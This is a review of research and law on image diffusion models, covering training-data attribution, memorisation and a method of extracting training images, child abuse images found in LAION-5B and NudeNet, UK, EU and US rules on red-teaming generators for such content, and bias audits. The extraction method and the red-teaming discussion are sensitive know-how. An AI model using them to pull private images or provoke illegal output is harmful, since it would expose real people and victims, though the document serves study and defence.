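A picture's loss can change without much change in what the model would generate. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence by the model's output. They add noise to the generated picture and ask how differently the original model and one retrained without image i would denoise it:

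τᵢ = average of [w · ‖F(x̂ₜ; θ) − F(x̂ₜ; θ₋ᵢ)‖²]

F is now the network's output, x̂ₜ is the generated picture with noise added, and w is a weight for the noise level. The definition also covers flow-matching models such as FLUX.

Retraining is still out of reach, so their method, TID, replaces the difference with a comparison of gradients:

τᵢ ≈ average of ⟨g(x̂), G⁻¹ g(xᵢ)⟩²

Here g is the gradient of the network's summed output instead of its loss, and G takes the place of H. TID approximates G separately for each layer, so it does not need random projection. Because the formula squares the comparison, an influential image gets a high score whether it pushed the model towards the generated picture or away from it.

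Liu and colleagues tested TID by retraining models on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 and COCO, and it matched or outperformed the best earlier methods. They also trained a fast version, TIDE (unrelated to the sparse autoencoders of the same name), which uses the diffusion model's own activations to represent each picture with as few as 768 numbers. TIDE keeps most of TID's accuracy with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation per query, and it attributes a picture faster than the model can generate one. Speed is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024, but no one has yet checked attributions for the largest models by retraining them.

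### What an artist might want to know

A single ranking of training pictures by influence mixes different kinds of influence. For "a watercolor illustration of Eevee, in a bamboo forest", one training picture may have supplied the Pokémon, another the watercolour style and a third the bamboo. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) presents a method that learns how much weight to give different parts of the network, with separate weights for subject, style and background, and retrieves different training pictures for each. This was possible because the researchers had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on data whose styles and subjects they knew.

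*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) assigns credit to the people or organisations that contributed data, which suits a payment scheme better than a list of individual images would. The credit relates to properties of the model as a whole.

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training pictures, without examining the model. It could therefore help with a closed generator if someone had the training data, but it would also give the same answer for two models that had learned different things from the same pictures.

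### Pictures that the models reproduce

Attribution is easiest when the model has memorised a training image and reproduces it almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for such cases by generating 500 pictures for each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, using the image's caption as the prompt. They counted an image as recovered if the average pixel difference between it and a generated picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.15. By this measure they recovered 94 images, or about one in 3,700. When they also inspected the pictures by eye, the total rose to 109.

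For Imagen, Carlini and colleagues tried only the 1,000 most-duplicated images and recovered 23, or 2.3%. This rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because the 1,000 most-duplicated images are a more extreme group than the top 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. They also recovered three outliers from Imagen and none from Stable Diffusion, which is better evidence that Imagen memorised more. They suggest this is because Imagen was larger and trained for longer on less data.

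Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. The researchers deliberately focused on duplicated images, so their results are weak evidence of how often the model memorises an image that appears only once. In a separate experiment, they trained 16 small models, each on half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

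In a related study published in December 2022, Somepalli and colleagues used image retrieval to match generated pictures with training pictures, and found copying even when they had not tried to provoke it. Carlini and colleagues say this study mainly measured similarity of content, or "style copying", while their own definition of memorisation requires a near-identical image. A new but perfectly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama would not count as memorised under the stricter definition, although a similar portrait of a private person might still harm that person's privacy.

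*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces memorisation in Stable Diffusion to the vectors from its CLIP text encoder. FLUX.1 uses T5 as well as CLIP, so the finding may not apply to it in the same way.

### Why the models do not memorise everything

In theory, a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would only produce copies of its training pictures. The network learns to remove noise from a finite set of pictures, and the best possible solution always reproduces one of them. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain why real models produce new pictures instead.

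They trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and checked the output throughout training. A generated face counted as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training picture as from the second nearest. Good new faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies appeared later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph:

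τ_gen ≈ 100,000

τ_mem ≈ 300 · n

With 1,000 photographs, copying would begin at about 300,000 steps, leaving 200,000 steps in which to stop training safely. With 10,000 photographs, it would begin at about 3 million steps. A wider network reached both points sooner.

The likely reason is that neural networks learn smooth patterns first. The features that all faces share are smooth, whereas the exact solution for a particular set of photographs changes abruptly between one photograph and the next. The more photographs there are, the longer the network takes to learn these abrupt changes. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying still came later with more photographs when every model had seen each of its photographs equally often, so models with fewer photographs did not copy sooner just because they saw each one more often. A mathematical analysis of a simplified network gave the same pattern.

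This fits Carlini and colleagues' explanation for Imagen, since longer training on less data brings a model closer to the point where copying begins. But the theory describes a whole dataset and does not predict which pictures a model will copy first. The extraction experiments suggest that duplicates and unusual pictures are most likely to be copied, even by a model that has memorised very little. The experiments with faces also used no captions, which help a Stable Diffusion user reproduce a specific picture.

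### Abuse images in LAION-5B

All of this research depends on training data that outsiders can inspect. The largest public source was LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION compiled from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. It contained about 5.85 billion image links with captions but no image files, so anyone who wanted to train on the images had to download them from the original sites.

The open index also let outsiders find illegal material. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the AI researcher Alex Champandard came across a link with a Spanish caption that seemed to describe child exploitation, and alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Someone had flagged a similar entry in August 2022, and a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead.

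In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from image files, with lists of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view abuse content. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that outside experts had validated 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected images.

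LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M on 19 December 2023. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, required the immediate deletion of such data. The withdrawal could not remove copies that others had already made. Thiel warned that anyone who had downloaded the pictures, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal images.

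LAION later complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, had sent advance copies of their results to the developers of the models they studied. Earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner. But LAION's leaders had known as early as 2021 that such material might be in their data, according to public chats that 404 Media found.

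### The cleaned version

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. The UK's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had supplied some 16 million hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and Thiel had supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes of the pictures in its dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 to protect users from tampered images. It could then remove 2,236 suspect links without opening them. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

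LAION's figure of 2,236 is a good estimate of the links to known abuse material, but not a limit on all the abuse material in the dataset. LAION calls it an upper bound on links to known material and says it refutes claims of many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead. But hash lists contain only images that someone has already identified, and the kind of hash LAION used changes completely if a picture is resized. Thiel's perceptual hashes could also match altered copies.

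Publishing a list of the suspect links would have shown people where to find illegal images, so LAION instead removed about 65 million links that a classifier and keywords had flagged, roughly 29,000 for each suspect link. Someone with an old copy can delete every link missing from the new version without learning which ones led to illegal images. A second, stricter version leaves out about 176 million links, including most pornography. Researchers must state their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading either version.

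### What auditors lost

For more than eight months, researchers had no official copy of the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, the most-studied image model. Re-LAION-5B restored a public reference dataset for training new models, but Stable Diffusion was not trained on it. The larger version of Re-LAION-5B differs from the original by only about 1% of links, and the difference matters most for questions about sexual content. An auditor who used the cleaned data to study the effect of pornography on Stable Diffusion would probably underestimate that effect, because LAION removed this kind of material.

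It may now be impossible to determine how much the abuse images affected the models. Thiel's report said that the images "likely" influenced the models, but could not show that the images made a drastic difference, since a model can combine what it has learned about children and about sexual activity. The direct test would be to train one model with the images and another without them. No ordinary laboratory could lawfully keep the images for that purpose, and the laws on what such a model might generate are a further obstacle.

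Closed datasets are even harder to audit. Carlini and colleagues could show readers pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion next to the originals, but could not do the same for Imagen because Google's training data were private. Stanford found the abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION had published its index. A company that scraped the same websites and published nothing could have the same images in its data without any outsider finding out. Knowing Machines, a research project that examined LAION-5B, says that few people have looked closely at what such datasets contain. If the public criticizes only developers who publish their data, developers have a reason to keep theirs secret.

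Thiel, by contrast, told reporters that a scrape of the entire internet should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made one at all, and needed much more rigorous attention before open release (PetaPixel, *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024). His report also recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Following that advice fully would have ended distribution of Stable Diffusion, the main subject of research in this field, although so many people had copies that it could hardly have disappeared.

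### NudeNet

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child sexual abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers had used to make image generators safer. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and developers use it to train classifiers that detect nudity. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the centre reports nearly 680 pictures that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. This proportion, about one in 1,000, is far higher than in LAION-5B. More than 120 of the pictures showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew. The review did not look for unknown material.

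The website Academic Torrents had offered NudeNet since June 2019 and removed the identified images after a notice from the centre. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. The centre examined 50 of them and found that 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used the classifier. The 13 groups may have had illegal images on their computers without knowing it. Those that used the classifier have to decide whether to keep using a detector trained partly on abuse images. Replacing it would make new results harder to compare with old ones.

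404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts for months, even though he had reported the dataset to a child safety organisation and his report led to its removal. Such cases give researchers good reason not to look closely at old datasets, or not to tell anyone what they find.

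### Privacy and copyright

Most recovered training images are legal to possess but may still be wrong to publish. Of the images Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. The researchers printed only pictures that public figures had chosen to put online. They noted that LAION's data also included medical photographs of patients, released by accident. Copyright limits publication too. 35% of the recovered images had an explicit notice restricting copying, and another 61% had no notice but might still be protected. Readers therefore see only some of the evidence and have to trust the researchers about the rest.

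When a developer won't say what a model was trained on, people also want to know whether their pictures were used. A membership inference attack tests for this, usually by checking whether the model's loss on a picture is unusually low. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists these attacks among four main privacy threats to diffusion models, but artists could also use them to check whether a model was trained on their work. On small models trained on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues identified over 70% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images.

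Such a result is more convincing when a larger share of the tested images were in the training data. Suppose an artist checks 1,000 pictures and 100 of them were in the training data. The test would flag about 70 correctly and 9 wrongly. If only 10 were in the data, it would flag about 7 correctly and 10 wrongly, so most of the flagged pictures would be false alarms. The method also needed access to the model's internals and a set of comparison models trained on known data. For a large image generator, each comparison model would cost millions of dollars.

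In a US copyright case, the court can order a developer to let the other side's lawyers and experts inspect its private training data, usually under a protective order that limits what they may disclose. An expert could then establish that an artist's pictures were in the data, and perhaps estimate their influence, but other researchers could not check the analysis.

The EU's AI Act requires less detail but applies more widely. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can include large image generators, must publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but don't have to list individual works. A photographer could learn from a summary that a developer had scraped the site that hosts her pictures, but not whether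 the developer kept them. Attribution methods need the pictures themselves, so researchers would still need access to the training data.

### Removing images without losing all the evidence

The case for removing abuse images holds however little they affect a model, because every new copy of the dataset could spread pictures of real victims further. Some victims appeared in LAION-5B repeatedly. CKPGToday's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023) reports that Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre called the use of their images in training "another slap in the face to victims". Keeping the images in ordinary research copies has little scientific value, because an audit can usually work with a count, a hash or a classifier score. The law also leaves researchers little choice.

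The case for removing the legal links is weaker. Most of the 65 million links missing from Re-LAION-5B are legal, and they help to explain how Stable Diffusion depicts women. LAION had a good reason to hide the illegal links among them, but researchers with legitimate questions about the legal ones now have no official source. LAION could publish statistics on the removed captions and websites, as long as the statistics did not help anyone find the illegal links.

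Hash lists are the compromise that has worked best so far, although they miss new images and depend on organisations that must handle the originals. LAION recommends them to everyone who builds a dataset from the web. The Canadian Centre also wants ethics boards to ask where a project's data come from, which might have exposed the problem with NudeNet much earlier.

With supervised access, researchers could answer questions that they cannot answer with hashes alone. Stanford's investigation already worked partly in this way. The researchers sent matches to an organisation with the authority to examine them and received confirmation without seeing the pictures. In principle, such an organisation could also run an attribution method on the images it holds and publish only the scores. It would need the model's weights, considerable computing power and staff who understand the method. For private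 or copyrighted pictures, a developer or a court-appointed expert could do the same. Outsiders could submit generated images and learn how concentrated the influence was among the training images, without receiving anyone's photographs.

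## Images that are illegal to generate, even for a test

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that removing abuse images from the training data might not be enough to stop a model from generating CSAM. The direct way to check is to prompt the model for such an image. If the model generates one, the tester has created CSAM, which is a crime in many countries even when the purpose is to make the model safer.

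In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, explains that UK law bans possessing and generating CSAM however it is made, including pictures of children who do not exist. Developers and child protection organisations therefore could not test models directly, and most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". Germany also punishes generation, possession and distribution, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026).

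Meanwhile, offenders are generating more of these images. In a report cited by AISI, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on one dark-web forum in a single month. IWF (2026) found more such images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

A tester needs only one picture to prove that a model can produce CSAM, but many attempts to show that it rarely does. If a service's safeguards fail on 0.52% of prompts, the rate OpenAI reported for sexual content from GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, a tester would need about 575 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 attempts. A model without safeguards might produce an illegal picture on almost every attempt, so testing it could create much more illegal material than testing a safer model.

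### What indirect tests can miss

Developers can learn something about the risk without generating an illegal image. They can compare training images with lists of known abuse material, check whether a service's filters block a request before image generation starts, or test how the model handles legal content, such as images of nude adults.

These methods have gaps, even apart from the limits of cleaning the training data. Testing a filter doesn't reveal what the model would draw without it. A model that can't draw nudity is probably safer than one that can, but users may be able to restore that ability by fine-tuning.

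Interpretability researchers have mostly avoided the subject too. Chen et al. and Yamamoto et al., for example, left out explicit content. These decisions were reasonable, but they leave little published evidence about how diffusion models represent the content that safety teams most want to prevent.

### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains both a new offence covering models made for CSAM and a power to protect authorised testers. Other recent provisions deal with fake intimate images of adults. They have come into force at different times:

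| Provision | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 66E and 66F of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Section 99 of the 2026 Act | Making or supplying tools for fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Sections 111 and 112 of the 2026 Act | Power to create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June 2026, but needs regulations |
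| Section 72 of the 2026 Act | Making, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |

Section 72, which applies to England and Wales, makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM or helping to create it, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which would include a file of model weights. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

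In its child sexual abuse material (CSAM) factsheet (2026), the UK government says the offence targets models "optimised to create CSAM". This suggests that the offence does not cover an ordinary image generator merely because someone could misuse it. But the word "optimised" does not appear in the offence itself, so the courts may have to decide borderline cases, such as a model fine-tuned on adult pornography that also turns out to produce CSAM.

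A defendant can avoid conviction by proving one of several defences:

- They received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- They did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. This applies to possession and supply, but not to making or adapting a generator.
- They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
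- They acted for one of the intelligence agencies, or for Ofcom, the regulator responsible for online safety.

Internet services also have some protection if they unknowingly store a generator that a user uploaded, as long as they remove it promptly once they know.

None of these defences is specifically for research. A researcher might argue that studying a CSAM generator helps to prevent crime, and the wording of that defence does not limit it to the police. But the researcher would have to prove this purpose, and a general study of how the model represents forbidden content might not qualify. The defence covers only the generator. Any images the generator produced would fall under other laws, which have their own defences.

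Once section 72 is in force, possessing the weights of a model adapted for CSAM would be an offence unless a defence applied. This would restrict interpretability research even when nobody generates an image.

### The defence for authorised testers

Section 111 allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to create defences for people whom the government has authorised to test whether a tool was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether it could create such material. The defences can also cover activities connected with such a test.

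The bill originally provided only for tests of child abuse image generators. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says ministers widened it because companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they want to test for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. They therefore cannot tell when safeguards have failed or verify that a fix works. The phrase "significant legal risk" is more cautious than AISI's description of a ban in all contexts, and leaves open the possibility that some existing defences apply in some circumstances. Relying on those defences for hundreds of tests would still be risky.

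For England and Wales, section 112 lists the offences to which a defence could apply. They include:

- making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic computer-generated ones;
- possessing other prohibited images of children, such as drawings;
- making, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator;
- creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults;
- possessing extreme pornography, and publishing obscene material;
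- possessing a "paedophile manual".

Section 75, which was also not in force in August, extends the offence of possessing such a manual to cover advice on creating CSAM. A laboratory's record of the prompts and settings that worked might count as such advice. The existing offence has a defence for people with a legitimate reason, but an explicit testing defence would give them more certainty.

The Act does not limit which kinds of organisation may apply for authorisation. AISI expects the government to authorise a small number, such as AI developers and third-sector organisations. According to the memorandum, officials in the Home Office or another department could also carry out tests. A university could apparently qualify, but an independent researcher would need government permission to do work that rivals or critics might want to check.

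The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and let ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not have to approve each tester or the conditions of each authorisation. The government wanted to be able to change these quickly as the technology developed.

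Sections 111 and 112 came into force in June, but they protect nobody until ministers make regulations and authorise a tester. By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that ministers had done either. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* calls the measure one of the first of its kind in the world, but no published results yet show whether it makes models safer.

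It is also uncertain how much interpretability work the defence would cover. Testing whether a model can create CSAM clearly fits section 111. Finding out why it can, or which components an engineer should change, fits only if the work is sufficiently connected with such a test. The government wants developers to be able to check their fixes, which supports a broad interpretation, but the regulations could be narrower.

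### Fake intimate images of adults

Testing whether a tool can "undress" an adult is legally easier, because consenting adults can supply their own photographs. But creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent has been an offence since February 2026, when the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought sections 66E and 66F into force.

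Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply tools for creating fake intimate images, often called nudification apps. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A tool is covered if a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would consider that it was for this use. The Home Office has published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

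Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to create such images without consent. They probably couldn't prove this without testing the safeguards, so the offence gives companies a strong reason to test.

The list in section 112 does not currently include the section 99 offence of adapting a model to create fake intimate images. An authorised tester could therefore get a defence under that list for creating such an image, but not for adapting a model to create one. This could matter to a team that fine-tunes a model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. The team might be able to rely on the defences for reasonable steps or crime prevention, and ministers can add the offence to the list.

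The EU's AI Act also bans nudification apps. The European Commission says the ban began to apply in December 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it took effect on 2 December and also covers AI-generated CSAM. The Act generally exempts research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market or in service, so the ban should not prevent a developer from testing a nudification safeguard with consenting adults before release. But the exemption does not override other laws, and a tester in Germany who generated CSAM would still be subject to German criminal law.

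### Testers under US law

US federal law has no comparable testing defence. A recent ruling might seem to make testing safer, but it offers researchers little protection.

In the Seventh Circuit case *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that a man used a modified copy of Stable Diffusion to generate hundreds of sexual images of children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor. They accept that the images in the charges do not depict a real child.

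A lower court dismissed the possession charge, and in August the appeals judges agreed. They relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to possess obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which it rejected the main arguments for banning virtual CSAM. The judges had concerns about applying these decisions to modern image generators but said only the Supreme Court could change them. The other charges remain.

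A company's tester would be in a very different position, because generating an image could count as production, which this ruling does not protect, and the tester would be working in an office rather than at home. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states. Testers can't be sure beforehand that an image will not depict a real child, since the model may have memorised a photograph of one.

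A tester's scientific purpose might not be enough to keep the pictures from being obscene. The legal definition excludes works with serious scientific value, but a court would look for that value in the work itself. The federal statute also has a defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them. This could help someone whose model produced an illegal image by accident, but it would not protect a planned series of tests, because it applies only to possession.

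Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify how obscenity and child pornography laws apply to generative AI. Clearer rules on possession would help prosecutors and defendants, but testers also need clear rules on production.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, has made the most direct case for protecting testers. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* traces how child-safety researchers began to find realistic AI-generated CSAM in early 2023. She told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders accept no such limits. Arkansas and some other states make exceptions for adversarial testing in their CSAM laws, but these do not protect anyone from federal prosecution.

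Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for responsible tests. She repeated the call in a New York Times article after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Newser, she compared the situation with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department acted to protect good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

### Should testing be mandatory?

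Some child-protection groups want developers to have a legal duty to test. The UK Act only allows testing, so a company that expects bad results can choose not to apply. The blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports legal protection for testers but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. If that is right, this protection alone would mostly help companies that already take the problem seriously.

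Developers can reasonably reply that the law must give them a workable defence before it imposes a duty to test, since otherwise it would require them to commit a crime. Small developers could also struggle to meet such a duty if testing requires a secure facility, specialist staff and fees. Governments could reduce this burden by letting an authorised organisation test models on developers' behalf.

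Even mandatory tests would miss much of the misuse. AISI acknowledges that checking a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, because offenders can adapt open models and run them on their own computers. Tests are likely to be most useful for hosted services, where a company can fix a failed safeguard for every user at once. They also have some value before an open release, which is the developer's last chance to withhold the weights.

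For this reason, AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, published a protocol that covers more than testing. It advises developers on reducing the risk that people can prompt or adapt their models to generate CSAM. It also suggests how hosting platforms can monitor for misuse, control access and respond to problems. Companies are not required to follow the protocol.

The strongest objection to wider testing is that it could spread the material it is supposed to prevent. Deleting the images after a test may not be enough, because with an open model and a deterministic sampler, anyone who obtained the prompts, seeds and settings could generate them again. Test records would therefore need nearly as much protection as the images. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult experts on safeguards against leaks, and the government's memorandum discusses the risk that an authorised tester might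 fail to follow safety conditions.

Testing could also harm the people who do it. AISI wants the rules to protect researchers' wellbeing, though the details are still to come. A classifier could judge most of the images so that fewer people see them, but the protocol lists reliable detection of CSAM in model outputs as an unsolved problem, so people would probably have to check at least some of the results. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* notes that AI companies often outsource adversarial testing to contractors in developing countries. Unless the rules cover contractors, the people who see the worst images could be those with the least legal protection and psychological support.

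A sensible compromise would be to concentrate direct tests in a few well-supervised organisations, which could stop each test once they had established a failure. This would limit how many images are made and how many people see them. But it would also make outside checks harder, so the organisations should at least publish their overall failure rates and a general description of their methods.

### Looking inside the model instead

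Yamamoto and colleagues' DAO uses the model's activations to answer questions about a picture, so it might let a tester avoid creating a finished image. In principle, the tester could stop the model at step 6 of 28 and use DAO to predict what the picture would have shown, without decoding it.

It is unclear whether this would be legal. UK law on indecent images of children can treat stored data as an image if someone could convert the data into one. The section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on image deletion orders likewise includes data "capable of conversion" into a photograph. A completed latent could well meet this definition, because it only needs decoding. It is much less certain how a court would treat the noisy latent after six steps, and a careful laboratory would want legal advice before trying it.

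Examining only the text encoder would avoid this problem, since it processes the prompt without creating a latent. *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* showed that the encoder's activations can help predict ordinary errors. But a text encoder can represent a request that the denoising network cannot draw, and generators with different abilities may share the same encoder.

Looking for features in the denoising network has a similar weakness. A model might have features for children and for sexual content without being able to combine them, just as FLUX.1 [schnell] had features for emptiness but still drew an unwanted cat. Finding no suspicious feature would not prove the model safe either, because sparse autoencoders and transcoders miss part of what a model represents.

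The hardest problem is checking whether any of these methods works for CSAM. Measuring DAO's accuracy on illegal content, for example, would require comparing its output with illegal images. Researchers could use legal images of nude adults instead, but good results on those would not show that the method also recognises child abuse.

Authorised testers could provide the missing comparison by running a limited number of direct tests, recording the activations and publishing only how often an internal method predicted the result correctly. If the method proved reliable, other laboratories could use it to screen models and refer doubtful cases to an authorised tester, who would need to generate far fewer images. No one has published such a study, and a method calibrated on one model might fail on another. For now, internal analysis can give developers a reason to investigate a model or block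 a request, but it cannot prove that the model is unable to produce CSAM.

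## Measuring social bias in generated people

Anyone with access to an image generator can legally ask it for pictures of doctors or cleaners, so researchers can test for social bias much more freely than for abuse imagery. Google named bias as one reason for withholding Imagen but published no figures on it. Outsiders have since measured bias in many other models, including closed ones.

In a standard audit, researchers write prompts that name an occupation but no gender or race, generate many pictures for each, label the people in them, and compare the results with a baseline, such as the real workforce. Most difficulties come from the labels and the baseline.

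### Two early audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. To label the faces by gender and race, they took photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, and averaged the CLIP vectors of each group's photographs. They then gave each generated face the label of the group whose average was nearest to the face's CLIP vector.

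By this measure, 99% of the software developers in the pictures were white, compared with 56% of those in the US workforce, and all the flight attendants were women. Stable Diffusion also reversed a real difference. It made most chefs white and most cooks non-white, although in the US a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white. Chefs earn almost twice as much as cooks, so here the pictures followed prestige more closely than the statistics. Changing the prompt often didn't help, and most pictures of "a white poor person" still showed someone with darker skin.

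Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) ran a larger audit, *Stable Bias*, covering 146 professions, with 210 pictures per profession from each of three systems. In one test, they used a captioning model to describe each picture and counted the captions that mentioned a woman or a man. Women accounted for 38% of these mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2, compared with 47% in the US labour statistics.

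DALL-E 2's result is surprising because OpenAI had already changed the service to diversify the people in such pictures, and Bianchi and colleagues had seen a range of skin tones in its occupation pictures. Luccioni and colleagues could use the model only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether they got the same model every day.

### Audits of newer models

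In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female. They used five wordings per occupation and generated 8,000 pictures. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The table's third column compares the share of women with US workforce figures, and the last column gives the average distance from a 50–50 split in either direction.

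| Model | Men | Women compared with workforce | Distance from 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | 29.1 points |

The share of men also varied with the wording, and more so in newer models. The standard deviation across the five wordings rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each wording had only 20 pictures per occupation. A model that generated men 80% of the time whatever the wording could easily show a standard deviation of about 9 points.

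*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two closed models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts that named no occupation, such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people in the 3,200 generated pictures looked white. Gemini mostly produced women, while GPT Image mostly produced men, with lighter skin.

Audits of the same or closely related models sometimes contradict each other. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models and found all but Stable Diffusion 1.5 fairly balanced by sex, but found larger problems with race and age. Gupta and Brown found more men in Stable Diffusion XL than in version 1.5. In their pictures, 80–92% of cleaners were men, whereas Luccioni and colleagues found that captions for cleaners mentioned women more often than expected from workforce figures. Bianchi and colleagues classified every nurse as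 a woman, but DeepFace labelled 35% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's nurses as men. Different prompts and labelling errors may each explain part of the disagreement.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose a classifier detects a proportion d of a group and wrongly adds a proportion f of everyone else. If the group's true share is p, the audit will measure:

m = p · d + (1 − p) · f

If a classifier has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will measure a true share of 30% as 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 27.5%. The result looks accurate because the missed cases and false alarms partly cancel out. But the same classifier would measure a true share of 10% as 12.5%, so if a new model raised the true share from 10% to 30%, the audit would show an increase of 15 percentage points instead of 20.

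An auditor who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (m − f) / (d − f) = (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) develops a statistical correction that uses the classifier's known accuracy. That accuracy must be measured on pictures similar to those being assessed, because a classifier that does well on photographs may do worse on generated faces.

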